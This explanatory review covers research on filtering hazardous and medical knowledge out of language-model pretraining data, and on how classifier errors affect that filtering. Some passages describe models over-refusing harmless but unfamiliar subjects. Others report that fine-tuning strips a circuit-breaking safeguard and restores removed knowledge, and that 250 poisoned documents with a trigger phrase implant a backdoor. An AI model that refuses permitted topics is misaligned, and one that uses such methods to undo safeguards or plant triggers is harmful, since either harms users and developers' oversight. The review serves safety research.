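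The ranking didn't carry over either. Chen and colleagues also had Sonnet review only the documents that the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained without any filter. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that a short set of rules may not capture what counts as harmful. Sonnet may have cleared ordinary research papers because they broke no rule, even though they contained the science that WMDP tests. Flagging such a paper is a false positive under the written rules, but removing it is correct if the goal is a lower WMDP score.

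The small model alone worked best, and adding the list of names did not consistently improve results. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and compared each model's score on harmful questions with its scores on science, mathematics, code, prose and general knowledge. At the threshold they highlight, 0.939, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Measured as points above chance, accuracy fell from 8.7 to 5.8, which is the reported relative fall of 33%.

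That percentage is less precise than it looks, because each accuracy has a reported error of 0.4 points. If this is a standard error, the data would fit a true fall of anywhere between about 22% and 44%. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results also tends to favour one that did well partly by chance.

The models didn't know much to begin with. If a model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and otherwise guesses among four options, the share of questions it knows is

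k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives about 12% before filtering and 8% after. By the same calculation, the *Deep Ignorance* model with the classifier in the last phase fell by half on multiple choice, from 24% to 12%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and models.

The remaining 5.8 points are even harder to interpret than those in *Deep Ignorance*, because Chen and colleagues report no version of the test without guessable questions. Suppose clues in the options raised both models' scores by three points. Knowledge would then account for 5.7 points before filtering and 2.8 after, so the filter would have removed about half of it instead of a third. But the remaining points could equally be knowledge from documents the filter missed. Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on harmful text or put the missing information in the prompt, though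 they recommend both as future work. Without such tests, the 33% reduction shows that filtering reduced a small amount of measurable knowledge, but not that the model lacks the rest.

### The price of the false positives

In the published version of *Deep Ignorance*, the team says it erred towards removing too much in order to miss less. That suits a filter aimed at facts, because losing one harmless page among hundreds of millions rarely matters. After seeing how little benchmark scores fell, the team concluded in its post on the paper that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

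Chen and colleagues don't report how much text their filter removed or the filter's precision, though they read some flagged samples and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. They chose the filter's threshold by its effect on the finished model, so false positives affected that choice only if they lowered a benchmark score. When the filter was too aggressive, performance on natural science fell first.

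Benchmarks can miss the damage from filtering errors if the errors are systematic, as they were in *Deep Ignorance*. Texts about the social and economic effects of COVID were common false positives. Even with the classifier in use, the filter removed an article on oil prices during the pandemic, the Wikipedia page of a basketball tournament cancelled because of it, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Losing millions of pages about the pandemic could leave a model with a poor understanding of recent history, and the team's general tests probably wouldn't reveal it. The team points out that better classifiers should reduce this damage.

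### If the flagged text had been tagged

Neither team trained a model on tagged data, so the effects of tagging are inferred here from their error rates. If the *Deep Ignorance* team had tagged the word list's 34.5 million flagged documents instead of deleting them, it would have deliberately kept about 3.9 million hazardous documents in training. The roughly 80,000 missed documents would then have made little difference to whether the model learned the hazardous knowledge.

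The model with circuit breaking still held the weapons knowledge, and it lost its safeguard after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. A tagged model also holds the knowledge, so it might lose its safeguard as easily if it were released to the public.

The "bad" tag would be a poor label for hazardous biology. Even on the enriched test set, 56% of the flagged documents were benign, and on the web the share was probably close to 90%. The tag would mostly mark text that mentions infectious disease, so a model prompted with "good" might avoid news about epidemics as well as weapons biology. Tagging would at least keep the pandemic pages in the training data, and the toxicity experiments of 2023 suggest that it can still control behaviour when most of the text tagged "bad" is harmless. A developer who wanted only to control behaviour could set the classifier's threshold at 0.5, which would flag about a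 ninth as many documents and probably give a cleaner tag, but would miss more hazardous documents.

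## Medical text removed token by token, with labels flipped on purpose

The teams that filtered weapons knowledge could only estimate their classifiers' error rates on real web text. Rathi and Radford chose a harmless subject, medicine, and made the labels less accurate in measured steps. Small models can learn enough medicine to test, whereas dangerous abilities only appear in models far larger than they could afford to train. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the filtered models were supposed to retain.

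The experiments trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb selected for educational value. The definition of "medical" was based on the exams chosen to test the models. Anatomy, virology, drugs and diagnoses counted as medical, but psychiatry, public health and pregnancy did not. A page about postnatal depression therefore counted as benign.

### Why a document label costs more benign text

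Most of the documents contained some medical language, often in small amounts. About 23% had no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical.

Suppose 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each match these counts, and a classifier ranks them perfectly by medical content. Suppose also that the 19 documents just below the flagged ones are 15% medical on average, and the next 40 are 3%.

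| Documents removed | Medical tokens removed | Benign tokens removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 18 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 69% | 50% |
| Top 37 | 11,850 | 25,150 | 91% | 32% |
| Top 77 | 13,050 | 63,950 | 100% | 17% |

Although the ranking has no mistakes, raising recall from 69% to 91% removes almost six benign tokens for every extra medical one. Removing the last 40 documents discards 32 benign tokens for each medical one. A token filter with perfect labels would remove only the 13,050 medical tokens.

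Labelling single tokens is harder, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had Claude pick out the medical features of a 9-billion-parameter model. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. Neighbouring tokens also counted if at least one of the features responded to them at all, so that the label covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". Running this on the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token.

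They then filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens with each kind of classifier and trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data. At any given loss on medical text, the models trained with the token filter were better at predicting biology text.

### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express a filter's effect as a compute slowdown. They plot the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against training compute, and find the compute at which an unfiltered model would match the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by this matching compute.

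For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending the trend line beyond the data.

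The 7,000-fold slowdown also sounds larger than the difference in loss it reflects. If ten times the compute reduced loss by 15%, a slowdown of that size would mean a loss less than twice as high. The other tests are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable decline on science questions outside biology. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model at least connected it with contaminated food. Bullying and social media were the causes given by a model trained with loss masking, which means it read medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them.

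Removal was also harder to undo when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers. Matching the unfiltered model took about four times as many tokens after removal as after loss masking, and about nine times as many as after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage at 1 billion parameters, where token removal required about twice as much fine-tuning as document filtering. The two studies used different classifiers and training algorithms, so the size of the advantage may depend on those choices.

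### Flipping the labels

To measure the effect of errors, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one with a fixed probability, from medical to benign or the reverse. They trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each flip rate. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so the flips added to an existing error. With a for the classifier's accuracy and r for the flip rate, the total is

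error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If the classifier has accuracy a and a fraction r of its labels are flipped at random, a label is correct when the classifier was right and the label wasn't flipped, with probability a(1 − r), or when the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it, with probability r(1 − a). The error rate is one minus the sum of these, which is 0.11 + 0.78r for an accuracy of 0.89. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%. At a flip rate of 50%, the error rate is also 50%, and the labels carry no information.

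Raising the error rate slightly above 11% made the filter much less effective, and further increases did progressively less damage. The slowdown on medical text roughly followed a power law in the error rate, so the change in slowdown depends on the ratio between two error rates, not their difference. Going from 11% to 15% multiplies the error rate by almost 1.4, while going from 40% to 44% multiplies it by only 1.1. The filter also has little effectiveness left to lose near 50%, where it masks a random half of all tokens.

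Flipping labels increases both missed medical tokens and wrongly flagged benign tokens. If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of token, a 10% flip rate raises each error rate from 11% to 19%. The filter's loss of effectiveness must come mainly from the misses, because masking more benign text would, if anything, make a model worse at predicting medical text, which would make the filter look more effective.

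The experiment has no results below 11% error, the range that would matter most to a developer with a good classifier. The 11% figure is uncertain, because Rathi and Radford describe the autoencoder's labels as noisy in systematic ways, and the classifier may be right in some cases where it disagrees with them. The added errors are also random, and systematic errors could produce quite a different curve.

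### Why the first few misses cost the most

Marosi and Antal (*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, 2026) ran a similar experiment with misses but no false positives, and their results may explain the shape of the curve. They trained models on records of chess games and masked the loss on most of the moves played in reply to a check, so the models still read those moves but were not trained to predict them. The share f of these replies that stayed in the loss corresponds to a classifier's miss rate.

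They compared each model with one that had trained on all the replies and was equally good at predicting everything else. The comparison uses the odds that the model prefers a legal reply to one that leaves the king in check. Relative to the fully trained model, these odds are multiplied by

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here τ is how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, divided by how much the skill's own examples add. It was about 0.15 early in training and fell to about 0.015 later. The table shows how many times lower the odds are than without filtering, calculated from these values.

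| Share of replies left in the loss | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7 times lower | 68 times lower |
| 3% | 6.4 | 23 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Late in training, leaving in 3% of the replies reduces the filter's effect from a factor of 68 to a factor of 23, while raising the share left in from 47% to 50% would hardly change it. When a model can learn little of a skill from the rest of the data, even a few direct examples add a lot.

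The formula predicted the chess results closely and a 7-billion-parameter language model's recall of capital cities fairly well. It fit several other skills well only after Marosi and Antal adjusted additional parameters to the data. They didn't test it on medicine. The formula plausibly applies to Rathi and Radford's curve, but this is unproven.

Marosi and Antal say that the formula also explains why filtering became more effective in Rathi and Radford's larger models, which progress further and so reach lower values of τ. By the same calculation, a given leak undoes more of the filter's effect in those models, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. Leaks also reduce the training needed to restore the skill later. Chess models trained with 3% of the replies left in needed only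 a quarter as much further training to acquire it as models trained with none.

When Rathi and Radford began masking only after 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective than if they had masked from the start.

### Flagging more text with the same classifier

A developer who can't improve a classifier can still lower its threshold. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens that their classifier masked, again training models with up to 521 million parameters. Given enough scale, masking more tokens gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss on other text. It also made the models worse on all text, so at any given size, the extra suppression raises the loss on other text.

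The proposed explanation is that a very low threshold removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the benign text, and a large enough model can learn the benign subjects from that. This assumes that the remaining text still covers those subjects.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can be an effective filter if the developer has enough compute. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier but not of a poor one. They also compared six classifiers of differing accuracy, each set to flag exactly 20% of the tokens, and the more accurate ones made better filters.

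Lowering the threshold still can't catch text that the classifier confidently mistakes for benign. It is no better at correcting random flips, because they are unrelated to the score.

### Learning from weak labels

The labels for these classifiers came from models far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford were training. A frontier developer may not have a stronger model to provide labels, and a specialised subject may lack suitable autoencoder features. Rathi and Radford therefore tested two kinds of lower-quality labels.

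First, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or documents, and each token got the label of the text around it. Many of these token labels must have been wrong, since half the tokens in a flagged document weren't medical. Token classifiers trained on them were still only slightly less accurate than those trained on token-level labels. They were also only marginally worse as filters, although the gap grew in larger models.

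The second test used a deliberately weak classifier, built on a model with 13 million parameters, to label text for training a classifier built on a much larger model. The larger classifier became more accurate than the weak one when both classified tokens, but it was consistently less accurate when both classified documents.

The weak classifier made systematic mistakes, like the labelling errors in clothing photographs that a neural network learned to reproduce. The larger token classifier evidently didn't copy all of the weak classifier's mistakes. This may be because a document provides hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so correct labels on similar tokens can outweigh a mistaken one. Whatever the cause, a developer with poor labels has a reason to filter by token, even if the labels describe whole documents.

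### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, so a model without medical knowledge might be unable to learn when to refuse a medical question. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests normally. They then tested the models on new examples of both.

The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model didn't learn to tell health questions from ordinary requests well, and refused the ordinary ones almost as often. It did somewhat better when the refusal was a single special token instead of a sentence.

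Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model has an easier task than a model learning to recognise toxicity, because it only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That doesn't work for toxicity, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences that the filter keeps.

To test this explanation, they checked whether small models' internal activity distinguished neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models trained with token filtering could separate either subject from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling the two subjects apart, as the explanation predicts if both are unfamiliar. The document-filtered model was better at telling them apart, presumably because it was trained on more medical text.

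A model trained on the filtered data can learn to refuse the whole missing subject, but not to refuse one part of it and discuss another. Lee, Han and Yun, who mark hazardous sentences rather than masking text as Rathi and Radford do, argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the material. The medical results are evidence against this claim for refusing an entire subject, but the model's failure to separate subfields supports it for finer distinctions.

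If the assistant refuses questions because their subject is unfamiliar, the classifier's errors would affect which questions it refuses. A harmless subject that the filter removed by mistake would be as unfamiliar as medicine, so the assistant might refuse questions about it. A medical subject that the classifier missed would be familiar, so the assistant might answer. Random errors would make the assistant worse at separating medical from harmless subjects in general, while systematic errors would lead it to misjudge particular subjects. Rathi and Radford didn't run the refusal test with flipped labels, so this prediction is untested.

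### Training against the removed text

In *DETER*, from November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi remove a fifth of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also take one suppression step, which makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model, but that was still only about 2 million tokens. Suppression makes false positives more harmful, because a harmless document used in these steps pushes the model away from useful knowledge, while one that is only removed is just missing from training. Glarou and Jaggi therefore set two thresholds on the same classifier. On their test documents, the removal threshold caught 99% of medical documents with a precision of 45%, while the suppression threshold caught only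 51% with a precision of 94%. Medical documents that the classifier misses stay in ordinary training, and suppression counteracts them only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so their results don't show how quickly either kind of error would reduce the benefit.

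## How much missed text teaches a model what was to be removed

When Rathi and Radford flipped labels, misses and false positives rose together. Shilov and colleagues raised only the misses, in a corpus where they knew every correct label. They had a language model translate all of TinyStories, a set of machine-written children's stories in English, into Spanish. The English text (466 million tokens) was the benign content, and the Spanish text (718 million) was the content to be removed. They left a chosen share of the Spanish in the text that a filter would pass, then trained 64-million-parameter models on the remaining text for one epoch.

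Forget loss was high when all the Spanish was removed, but it dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. The drop was steep partly because lowering a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data than lowering it from 3 to 2, as the first examples teach common words and spellings. Shilov and colleagues reduced this effect by adjusting the overall probability of each vocabulary item before measuring the loss, but this adjustment can't supply grammar or word order. A few missed stories can therefore lower forget loss a lot without enabling the model to write a story in Spanish.

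Even a 1% miss rate leaves about 7 million tokens of Spanish in this corpus, or 1.5% of the remaining text. In the worked corpus, the classifier missed 10% of the target, but the contamination rate was only 0.10%.

Spanish is also unusually easy to learn from a small amount of missed text. Children's stories share a small vocabulary and one grammar, so each missed story helps the model predict all the others, whereas a missed page about one chemical reaction does little to help it predict a page about another. The filtered models had also been trained on the English version of every story, so they lacked only the language. The steep first part of the curve is therefore good evidence about a skill that all the target text requires, but weaker evidence about separate facts.

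### The leakage measure

Shilov and colleagues were mainly testing an alternative to filtering called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves a small part of the network for the target, here Spanish: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Text marked as Spanish changes only the reserved parameters. English text that the developer is sure about trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off. All other text, including the missed Spanish, trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

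The reserved part has already learned Spanish from the marked stories, so it tends to handle the missed Spanish stories too. Learning from them therefore mostly changes that part's parameters, even though nothing forces it to. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked for it by measuring how strongly unmarked test stories would change each part of a trained network, and found that Spanish stories mainly affected the reserved part.

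To measure how much Spanish still reached the rest of the network, they trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish. They could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given forget loss:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same forget loss / Spanish tokens missed

With 20% of the Spanish missed, or about 144 million tokens, the masked model had the same forget loss as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was therefore a little under 0.007. For filtering, leakage is always 1 by definition rather than by measurement, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on the benign text plus whatever the classifier missed.

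Since 965,000 tokens are about 0.13% of the Spanish, a filter would need a recall of roughly 99.87% to match what masking achieved with a recall of 80%. But masking also raised the model's loss on English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, that loss was about what a filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues also varied both kinds of error in a grid. They report only the difference in loss between masking and filtering at each combination, so the grid shows which method did better but not how each method's loss changed. Masking had the higher forget loss wherever recall was below 100%, especially at recalls between 40% and 80%. It also had the higher retain loss over most of the grid, but this gap narrowed as the classifier got worse, probably in part because each wrongly flagged English story left the filtered model with less to train on. The false positives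 were random, and one children's story is a fair substitute for another, so the grid doesn't show what happens when a filter removes most of a benign subject.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage on more realistic material in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module. When they deleted the labels from half of the training data, a filter had to treat the unlabelled text as general-purpose text, and their method removed the target abilities much better than the filter did. They leave open what happens when labelling errors are not random.

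### Biology that nobody labelled

In their second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, without planting any errors. They labeled each article with only the topic that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Articles labeled biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only these articles, so any biology in articles on other topics remained. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

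The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each model's loss. A figure of 95% means the model predicts the text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

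The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the same total compute on fewer subjects, and so trained more on general knowledge.

The model seems to have learned little from the biology that the weak filter missed. Also removing the neighbouring subjects raised the figure for biology by only one point, while greatly worsening performance in those subjects. The two filters also gave similar results in fine-tuning, where the weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model and the strictly filtered one needed 92 million. However, the same classifier had labelled the test articles as biology, so the test might not detect what the model learned about how a virus spreads from an article labelled as medicine.

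Recovery can also be far faster. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to bring their largest filtered model to the unfiltered model's loss. Their model was about four times as large and was trained on web pages, many of which may have contained medical passages that document filtering missed. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the faster recovery to missed text.

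### Could a tag absorb missed text?

The post *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the approach that Selective Gradient Masking builds on and compares it with DEMix, a design that gives each kind of text its own expert (a separate block of parameters) and uses one expert per layer at a time. DEMix doesn't absorb missed text, because the expert that learned from the marked text is inactive when the missed text arrives. Absorption therefore requires the parameters that learned from marked text to be active on unmarked text too. Those parameters must also be separable from the rest so that the knowledge can be removed afterwards.

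An ordinary tagged model meets the first condition, since it uses the same parameters after either token. It doesn't meet the second, because deleting the "bad" token would leave everything the model learned from text that followed it in the shared parameters. Tags therefore can't reproduce the result with 144 million missed tokens if the goal is for the model to lack the knowledge.

Nobody appears to have measured whether tags can still control a model's behaviour when the classifier misses some text, so the following is conjecture. Suppose the model has learned Spanish from stories marked "bad", and a missed Spanish story follows "good". The model would predict the first words poorly, but it could then tell from them that the story is in Spanish and predict the rest well. Most of the story would therefore teach it little, and only the opening would strengthen the link between "good" and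 Spanish. That might limit the damage from a long missed document but wouldn't remove it, since a model that fits the data perfectly would still start Spanish stories after "good" at the contamination rate. A researcher could test this by counting how often models trained with different miss rates switch to Spanish after "good".

### How often a model must meet a fact

Unlike a language, which recurs in every sentence, a particular fact may appear in only a few documents. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models store by training them on invented biographies. They counted exposures, the number of times a fact appears during training, whether in the same or different words.

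Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Each of the invented birth dates carries about 16 bits, so storing one takes the equivalent of about 8 parameters at 1,000 exposures and 16 at 100. These figures come from models trained only on the biographies they were supposed to learn.

Missed text can be much harder to learn because it competes with a great deal of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by filling seven-eighths of the training tokens with "junk" biographies of 100 million other invented people. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for those facts was 20 times lower than without junk. After 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than the junk-free result at 100. Web text contains both this varied kind of junk and repetitive junk. When the junk instead repeated facts about the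 same 1,000 people, it did no harm, so the damage comes from having a huge number of other facts to learn and not from dilution alone.

The models learned almost nothing about the people in the large junk set. If the useful set had 100,000 people with 100 exposures each, someone in the junk set would appear 0.7 times on average. That is the closest case here to a fact that gets past a filter once. In the worked corpus, surviving facts had between one and 20 copies, well below the 100 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li treat as insufficient training. But Allen-Zhu and Li used models with at most about half a billion parameters, and they didn't look for the smallest number of exposures a larger model would need to learn a fact.

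They also found that putting a special token in front of the useful biographies reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token evidently helped the models pick out text worth memorising. This should worry developers who tag hazardous knowledge, because a tag on weapons biology might likewise make the model learn more of it than it would have without tags. This is an extrapolation from invented biographies, and the effect should be weaker when most of the flagged text is benign, as it was with the word list in *Deep Ignorance*.

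### A threshold that moves with model size

Gu and colleagues, whose smallest models learned no biographies until these passed a certain share of the training data, also worked out how that threshold should change with scale. Storing a fact pays off only if the fact is frequent enough to beat the next best use of the model's limited storage, which is predicting ordinary web text slightly better. Web loss typically falls with model size M as a constant plus a multiple of M^(−α), so the benefit of using more space for web text shrinks as the model grows. This gives a threshold frequency of

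f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

They measured an exponent of 1.15 on invented biographies, fairly close to the 1.28 they predicted from the web loss. They also looked at questions based on Wikipedia, using page views to estimate how common each fact is. In three families of public models, larger models again knew rarer facts, although the exponent varied between families.

The measured exponent implies that a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, as a share of its training text. Developers usually give larger models more text. If this one gets ten times as much, it needs only about 30% fewer copies of a fact to learn it, but a classifier with the same recall lets through ten times as many, assuming the extra text has the same mix of subjects. To keep a fact just below the threshold for learning, the miss rate would have to fall by a factor of 14, for example from 10%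 to 0.7%.

This calculation assumes that every fact is equally hard to learn and that training continues until the model has made the best use of its storage. In practice, some facts are harder to learn than others, and documents state them in different ways. Gu and colleagues compressed some Wikipedia biographies into short lines giving a name, birth date and occupation. They added these lines, up to 30% of the original token count, while keeping the overall share of biographical text the same, and this made a model learn about 20 times as many facts. A missed table of reaction conditions may therefore teach a model more than a missed article of the same length, and a count of missed tokens doesn't capture this difference.

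### Why 250 poisoned documents are a poor guide

Research on sabotage provides evidence that a small, fixed number of documents can change a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger later made the model write gibberish.

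The poisoning attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In a second test, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data.

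The worked corpus contained 1,000 missed documents, four times as many as this attack needed, but they were spread over hundreds of facts, most with two or three surviving copies, whereas all 250 poisoned documents teach the same rule. The trigger is also chosen so that clean text contains no evidence of what should follow it. A stray fact appears among ordinary words that are followed by many other things elsewhere in the corpus.

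The poisoned behaviour requires almost no new knowledge. Gibberish has no content to memorise, and a model that switches to German must already have learned some German. Each poisoned document also gives the model hundreds of tokens of practice at the behaviour, whereas a page the filter missed might state a reaction temperature once. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples.

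Missed text can still be harmful. Unlike random tokens, missed documents on one subject can support one another, and a model can combine them with science that the filter permits. The poisoning result shows that a tiny percentage of a corpus can affect a large model, but it doesn't establish how many missed pages a developer can safely tolerate.

### Do larger models need better filters?

Shilov and colleagues cite the poisoning result to argue that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers for the same protection. They apply the result to mislabelled text in general, although Souly and colleagues tested only text designed to change the model. The threshold calculation supports the same conclusion with evidence more closely related to factual knowledge, but it is also an inference.

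The measurements seem to show the opposite. Rathi and Radford's filters became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their classifier made mistakes at every size. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters with virology as the target, and the filtered model again fell further behind the unfiltered one as both grew. Their result is only weak evidence about missed text, because they sorted the text by source and could remove all the virology papers, so they could miss only the virology that appeared in the general text.

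Much of the conflict comes from the two sides measuring different things. Both scaling studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. Suppose a small unfiltered model answers 30% of hazardous questions from knowledge and its filtered counterpart answers 2%, while for a large pair the figures are 90% and 10%. The gap has grown from 28 points to 80, yet the large filtered model answers five times as many of the questions from knowledge as the small one. Roland and colleagues give the same caveat about their own results, where the bigger models are still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. A developer worried about what a released model can do needs the absolute figure.

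Marosi and Antal's formula from the chess experiments suggests how both claims could be true even in relative terms. A filter that left in 10% of the examples it was meant to remove still became more effective as training went on. But under the formula, such a filter can lower the odds of a correct reply by at most a factor of 10, however long training continues, whereas a filter that misses nothing has no such limit. If larger language models behave like chess models trained for longer, a filter with a fixed miss rate would become more effective with scale until it neared a ceiling, which only a lower miss rate would raise. No experiment has yet followed filtered language models far enough to find such a ceiling.

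Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, with very capable models learning dangerous skills from the few samples a filter misses. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) offer indirect evidence that larger models can use text that smaller ones can't. They added web documents with the words in random order to a small training corpus. This made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but after enough passes through the data, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of scrambled text than with none. Scrambling a sentence still leaves related words, such as "France" and "Paris", near each other. The fragments that a filter leaves behind might similarly teach a large model something, though Mohri and colleagues measured general prediction, not recall of particular facts.

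Their results also bear on false positives. After many passes over the data, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. Text that looks worthless in a small experiment may be useful to a larger model, so tests on small models could understate the harm from wrongly flagged documents as well as from missed ones.

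A direct test would train models of several sizes on filtered corpora with the same miss rates, then measure how much each model knows about the removed material in absolute terms. The leakage experiments by Shilov and colleagues contain a small version of this test, because their baselines were ordinary models of 8 million to 64 million parameters trained on known amounts of Spanish. Comparing how much Spanish each size needs to reach the same forget loss would show whether larger models learn more from the same amount of missed text, at least for a language and over that narrow range of sizes.

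## Harm tags on web-scale pretraining data

The 2023 control tokens steered models with 124 million parameters. Maini and colleagues used their harm tag in models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens of educational web text, mathematics, code and synthetic text. Their search procedure uses the model's own predictions of the tag, so classifier errors can also affect the output through those predictions.

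### A scorer built for recall

The team treated GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the correct answers when it tested its scorers. The ratings run from 0 for safe to 5 for highly unsafe, and the rubric is broad. Mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol gets a 1, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs can get a 2, and hate speech and instructions for crimes get a 5.

The test used about 3,000 held-out texts, 15% of which GPT-4o-mini had rated 1 or higher. The last column of the table comes from the counts that Maini and colleagues published for each score.

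| Scorer | Recall, texts rated 1 or higher | Recall, texts rated 3 or higher | Safe texts scored 1 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 77% | 68% | 7% |
| Mid-sized language model | 89% | 52% | 24% |
| Higher of the two scores | 95% | 75% | 26% |

The combined scorer's precision is about 39%. Of the texts it passed, 1.2% were unsafe, and most of those were rated only 1. A profanity checker used for an older corpus caught 3% of the texts rated 1 or higher, although it was not designed for this rubric.

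All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini. If it misses some kind of harm, a classifier trained on its ratings will probably miss it too, and the test will count the shared error as correct.

The team also tried other language models as scorers, and some of their mistakes were systematic. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation because of a joke about a glowing ball in the sky. Another gave Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity". The final scorer used neither model, but its false positives may also depend on particular words and subjects.

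### Rewriting the flagged text

Text that scored 0 went into training unchanged. A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. The team turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles on the ethics involved.

Rewriting changes the effect of a false positive. If a harmless page scores 2, rewriting keeps most of the information that filtering would have removed, but it may add unnecessary warnings. If a harmless page scores 4, it becomes the basis for a refusal. In the published counts for the combined scorer, 71 completely safe texts scored 4 or 5, slightly more than the 67 that deserved such a score. The 71 is probably too high, since the separate counts for the two scorers imply a maximum of 29, but some of the refusals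 must still have been based on harmless text.

The main safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, judges the answers. This avoids a weakness of the 2023 experiments, which used the same scorer to label the training data and score the output.

Training the models as assistants, with some examples of refusal, reduced the rate to 1.6% or less for every version. The team then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, and much of the unsafe behaviour returned. The table gives the rates after this fine-tuning. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

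| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus articles on ethics | 23.0% |
| Plus harm tags and the search procedure | 8.3% |

(The paper's chart has 23.0% in the fifth row, but its text has 20.0%.)

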